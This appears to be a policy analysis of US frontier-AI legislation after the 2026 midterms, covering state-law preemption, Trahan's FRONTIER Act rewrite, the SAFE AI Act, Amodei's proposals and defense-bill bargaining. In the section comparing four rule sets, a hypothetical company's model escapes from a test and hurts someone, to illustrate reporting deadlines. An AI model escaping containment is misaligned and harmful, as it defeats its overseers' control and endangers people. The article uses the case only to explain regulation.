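Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) calls the wins historic. In a letter published on 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a newly reelected Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote that his party "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate after victories in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

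Republicans had controlled both chambers during every attempt to override state AI laws since 2025. They would control what came to a vote for two more months.

### The votes after January

If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill, so 41 of the other 44 senators could still block most bills. A preemption bill backed by all 44 Republicans would need 16 Democrats, compared with seven votes from outside the party in the old Senate. Democratic leaders would also have to bring it to the floor, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Speaker-designate, will make that decision in the House.

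Democrats are also short of votes. Trump stays in office until January 2029, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to reach 67. Josh Hawley and a few others have backed binding rules for AI developers, but they number far fewer than 11.

So neither party can pass an AI law alone, as was true before the election, but the election has changed what happens if they fail to agree. The state frontier laws continue, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, and Republicans can no longer threaten to bring up something worse for the states. Companies that want relief from state laws get none. Democrats can accept that outcome more easily than Republicans can, but it has a drawback for them too, because California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model, and people who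 want such a power need Congress.

Congressional committees can investigate without 60 votes or a president's signature. Hendrix and Jackson are tracking the investigations that Democrats have promised, including ones into AI companies, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. A committee could subpoena the audit reports that, under the accord, go only to each company's own board. The companies would object that the reports contain trade secrets, but a committee can usually overrule that objection. A subpoena may be the quickest way for outsiders to find out whether the six companies are keeping their promises.

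One planned investigation is also relevant to the FRONTIER Act. On 23 November Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and of what he called abuse of power by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The July version of the bill would let Lutnick suspend a frontier model in an emergency. Democrats who think he has abused his existing powers are unlikely to want to give him this one, at least without tighter limits.

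### AI in the campaign

AI was rarely the main issue for candidates, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Data centers were the exception. The technology newsletter *AI* reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Parekh, 2026). Data centers can raise household electricity bills, while hardly any voters have had a reason to think about preemption.

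Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the vote. The sell-off does not show which policy investors feared, and tougher rules for data centers would threaten Nvidia's sales more directly than the survival of SB 53 would.

The industry had spent heavily, and preemption was one of its main reasons. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the accord. The group wants a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta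 planned to spend $65 million on state races.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised more than six times that amount by then.

The outcome was bad for preemption, but it is hard to say how much Leading the Future's spending affected it. The group supported candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory was not simply a defeat for it, and some of the Democrats who take office in January may have had its help. Its spending may also discourage legislators from sponsoring bills like the RAISE Act, because they now know the group could spend against them.

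### Trahan drops the ceiling

On 19 November Lori Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her updated FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service reported that the full text would follow. The July bill, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from regulating catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date. The new version would make federal law a minimum standard, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their frontier AI laws and pass stricter ones. It would also provide for independent evaluators, corrective orders and an Office of AI Security.

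The timing probably explains most of the change. In the summer, Republicans controlled the House, so Trahan needed their votes, and they wanted preemption in return for federal duties. After the election she had more reason to worry about her own party, whose leaders had resented the July bill. A federal floor should pass a Democratic House without much trouble, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors had accepted federal duties in exchange for preemption, and the rewrite removes the preemption.

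Corrective orders would fill a gap in the July bill, which gave the government few ways to act when an evaluator found a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency. Ordering the company to correct the weakness is an obvious middle step. How well such orders work will depend on who can issue them, how much evidence they require, and how quickly the company can get a court hearing.

Trahan will have to decide whether to keep some less noticed parts of the July text that also matter to the states. The version published by the U.S. House of Representatives protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits under federal and state law if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an evaluator's willful misconduct. A plaintiff would have to sue in federal court and prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than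 in most civil cases.

This is preemption too, although it sits outside the section on state laws, and the summary Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published in July does not mention it. A decent argument for it is that few firms would agree to assess catastrophic risks if one mistake could bankrupt them, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Evaluators would also still have a reason to be careful, because the government must revoke an evaluator's license if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But revoking a license does not compensate the people who were hurt. If the clause survives, a bill presented as a floor will still limit one kind of state lawsuit.

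The July bill also gave state attorneys general only limited independence in enforcing the federal rules. Once the US attorney general had sued over a violation, no state could sue over it. If a state had sued first, a federal suit would freeze the state's case, which could resume only if the federal suit ended without a binding decision on the merits. The Justice Department could therefore take over a California case and settle it cheaply. California would have some reason to worry about this, because the department sided with xAI against both Colorado and Minnesota in 2026.

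Safety advocates also criticized the bill's treatment of whistleblowers. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report a violation, which slightly overstates the problem. The July bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence. But it gives employees nowhere to report that their company is ignoring its safety framework if no incident has occurred yet, and it doesn't stop the company from firing whoever speaks up.

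### The SAFE AI Act

Also on 19 November, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, the two Democrats who had objected to Trahan's preemption clause in October, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Their October preview had centered on a new federal agency with an "emergency switch" for models.

Maloy's support for the bill matters because some Utah Republicans want their state to write its own AI rules. State legislator Doug Fiefia, for example, tried to pass a frontier AI bill that the White House opposed. A Republican from such a state can support federal standards without wanting to override her own legislature. With enough Republicans like her, Democrats could pass a safety bill without trading away state laws, but so far she is the only one on this bill.

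The two proposals also differ in who sets the safety standards. Trahan's builds on the developer's own safety framework and has outsiders judge it. The October idea would have a federal agency set the standards, which leaves companies less room to define what counts as safe but requires a much more capable agency. An outline settles little of this, and supporters of regulation again have two bills when a single bill might do better.

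### One company under four sets of rules

Applying the real rules to an imaginary company makes the difference between a floor and a ceiling easier to see. The company is a San Jose developer that has trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. It had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years.

SB 53 treats the company as a large developer because its revenue is above $500 million, so the company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The July FRONTIER Act imposes a similar duty only on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. This company is $100 million short of that threshold, so only the state duty covers it.

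California law now requires the company to publish its framework and follow it. If the company breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. No federal law requires anything similar.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company can probably take the framework down, although it might first have to defeat California's argument that SB 53 survives because its duties are not "new". It would still have to publish a federally required report with each new model. That report must include the risk assessments the company made under its framework, but a company without a framework may have none to include.

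The gap would close if the company grew. Once its three-year spending reached $1 billion, it would have to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor within 90 days or within a year of the bill becoming law, whichever was later.

Under Trahan's rewrite, federal law would be a floor, so the company would keep following SB 53 whatever federal threshold Trahan chooses. It would also have to meet any federal duties that apply to a company of its size. California could later require an outside audit too, which the company would have to pay for.

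If Congress passed a bare moratorium like the House's 2025 ban, SB 53 would remain law, but California could not enforce it and no federal duty would replace it. The company did not sign the accord, so it has made no voluntary promise either. It could leave its framework online to please customers but ignore it when convenient, subject only to whatever general laws against deception the ban left in place.

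For incident reporting, by contrast, the federal deadline is stricter. Suppose the company's model escapes from a test and someone is hurt.

| | Publish and follow a safety framework | Report the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Yes, under SB 53 | To California within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| July FRONTIER Act | Probably not | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours; to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
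| Trahan's rewrite | Yes, under SB 53 | To California as now, plus any federal report |
| Bare moratorium | No | No |

The July bill would require reports to the government 12 days sooner than California's ordinary deadline does. But companies would have to report through a system that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to build, while California's own reporting rule would end the day the bill took effect. The bill would therefore create a gap of up to half a year in which an escape that posed no imminent danger might go unreported.

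The floor also has a drawback, because the company might have to report the same escape to two governments on two deadlines. California could avoid that by accepting the federal report in place of its own, as SB 53 allows. There is no such option for the framework, so if New York and Illinois asked for different contents, the company would have to write one document that met every government's requirements.

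The example also depends on the company being mid-sized, and there are probably few like it because training at this scale is expensive. If the company spent $1.1 billion, the July bill would require a framework, a yearly outside audit and a published version of the results, which is more than SB 53 requires. The ceiling in the July bill would therefore have tightened the rules for the largest developers while loosening them for a company just below the spending threshold.

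### A select committee for the Senate

Hickenlooper had written his letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland during the race for majority leader. He wanted the winner to have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation", including support for outside evaluators and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper wants the United States to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. His letter did not mention state AI laws.

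The letter's main procedural proposal was a Select Committee on AI with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had asked for a bipartisan one on the day of the accord (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

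The Senate can create such a committee by its own resolution, so Trump could not veto it. Opponents could still filibuster the resolution, and Democrats would then need a few Republican votes to end debate. The resolution would also have to specify whether the committee could send bills to the floor or only investigate and advise.

Senators' interests diverge on that choice. Bills on frontier AI now go mostly to the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell is in line to take over from Ted Cruz. Cruz has used the chair to decide which AI bills get a markup, and as the senior Republican he would still have a say there. Ron Wyden of Oregon, a Democrat who has written AI bills for years, is in line to lead the Finance Committee, which handles trade and taxes. A select committee would take some power from committees like these unless its role were only advisory.

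Hickenlooper said the new committee could "complement" the others, which suggests the weaker version. Congress has tried something similar twice. The Senate's 2023 forums and the House's 2024 task force taught members a great deal and produced a roadmap and a report, but no law on frontier AI. A select committee with subpoena power and a permanent staff could do more, especially in investigating incidents that companies would rather not disclose. It looks like a poor way to pass a bill quickly, because hiring the staff alone would take months and Cantwell's committee already exists.

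### The lame-duck session so far

The annual defense bill was again the most likely vehicle for preemption. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Since the election, the AI fight over the NDAA has been about chips. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued on 17 November against using the bill to restrict AI chip exports. Jeffries' statement on Nvidia six days later also touched on export controls in the bill. On 3 December Congress was still weighing stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

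By 6 December, no preemption clause had surfaced publicly in the defense bill or any other year-end bill, and the Republican push that Democrats feared in October had not appeared. This is limited evidence that no push is coming, because supporters of the 2025 attempt also kept their text private, and that year's final defense bill came out only in December. Congress could still add a clause to the defense bill or a spending bill before the session ends.

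It has become less likely, though, because Senate Democrats would have to supply votes for preemption weeks before they take over, and they would need a very good offer to do that. Republicans have also lost their best bill for the purpose. In October, the July FRONTIER Act was the only complete bill that combined preemption with federal duties and had a Democratic co-author. Since 19 November that co-author, Trahan, has been promoting a version without the ceiling on state laws, and any Republican who attached the July text to the defense bill would have to explain why she was no longer promoting it.

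Zvi Mowshowitz warned that supporters of a moratorium would try again. They did in 2025, but so far they have not in the autumn of 2026, though they may yet do so. The chip dispute shows that members still see the defense bill as a way to pass AI policy, so a measure with enough support in both parties could pass that way.

### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law on frontier AI. In Parekh's account, the central proposal is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would require a developer to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for itself.

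The rest of the plan would intrude further into the companies' operations than any state law does. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, whether or not they plan to release it. The government, or testers it licenses, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the same kind of access as employees, much as bank examiners work inside banks. An agency could stop a company from training a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh calls this close to a license to train.

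In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for research. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they let a company continue development if it makes the model safer. A limit on computing power would slow all companies, however careful they are.

He thinks a federal bill should be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he noted that he had publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to override state laws with nothing in their place. He also offers his principles to state legislatures and foreign governments. He thinks obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, and a negotiator would want to know in which areas. For example, even a supporter of state laws would find it awkward if two states set different waiting periods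 for the same model.

The essay also helps explain why Anthropic had objected to the Commerce Department's powers in the Senate draft by John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Amodei now accepts that officials could have the power to block even training, but he wants them to follow a defined process so that they cannot make what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. That condition is understandable after the Fable 5 ban in June.

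OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also published an essay the same day. They called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities should exceed people's, with companies raising the limits only as safeguards are shown to work. According to Parekh, they named no government role or means of enforcement. Their proposal is close to the accord's approach and does not address preemption.

### Is it regulatory capture?

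David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors who cannot afford to comply.

The charge deserves an answer because the plan would help Anthropic in some ways. A rich company can pay for testing, examiners and lawyers. It can also wait two or three months more easily than a challenger trying to catch up and satisfy investors. If all the leading laboratories have to slow down together, their ranking may stay the same, and Anthropic is near the top. People who leave Anthropic might also go to work for the agency that regulates it, as has happened in banking.

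Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Thresholds based on ability would apply first to companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single federal one, with no role for state legislatures or trial lawyers, but Amodei asks to keep a role for both. Sacks's suspicion applies at least as well to Leading the Future's call for one national policy, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president have paid to promote. Congress could also reduce the risk of capture without giving up the plan, for instance by exempting developers well behind the frontier and limiting staff moves between the agency and the companies.

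### Bargaining under a veto threat

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the divided government as useful. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that many members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules, but their bills must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono says this should push Congress towards modest regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

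Londono's bargain could plausibly become law, because Trump could sign disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection much more easily than a power to block training. But it depends on Democrats preferring a modest federal law to none. With SB 53 in force and New York's act about to join it, a light federal law would add little in those states, and if it barred stricter state rules, it would remove some of what those state laws require. The bargain would appeal to Democrats mainly if it set a floor that states could exceed, which is the version that companies seeking relief from state laws want least.

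The White House has given no sign of accepting a floor. Its March framework asked Congress for a ceiling on rules for AI development, and the executive order against state AI laws is still in place. Sacks's reply to Amodei was in line with Trump's praise for self-regulation in September. But the administration's actions have been less consistent than its language, as the Fable 5 ban showed.

A veto threat is also weaker against the annual defense bill than against a separate AI safety bill. Trump can reject a separate bill with little political risk. If Democrats put a floor in the 2027 defense bill, he would have to veto military funding policy to stop it, and Republicans who had voted for the rest of the bill would have to decide whether to back him. They did not back him when he vetoed the defense bill in December 2020. When Republicans tried to pass preemption through the defense bill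 in 2025, Democrats complained and the armed services committees resisted. The committees may be just as reluctant when Democrats ask.
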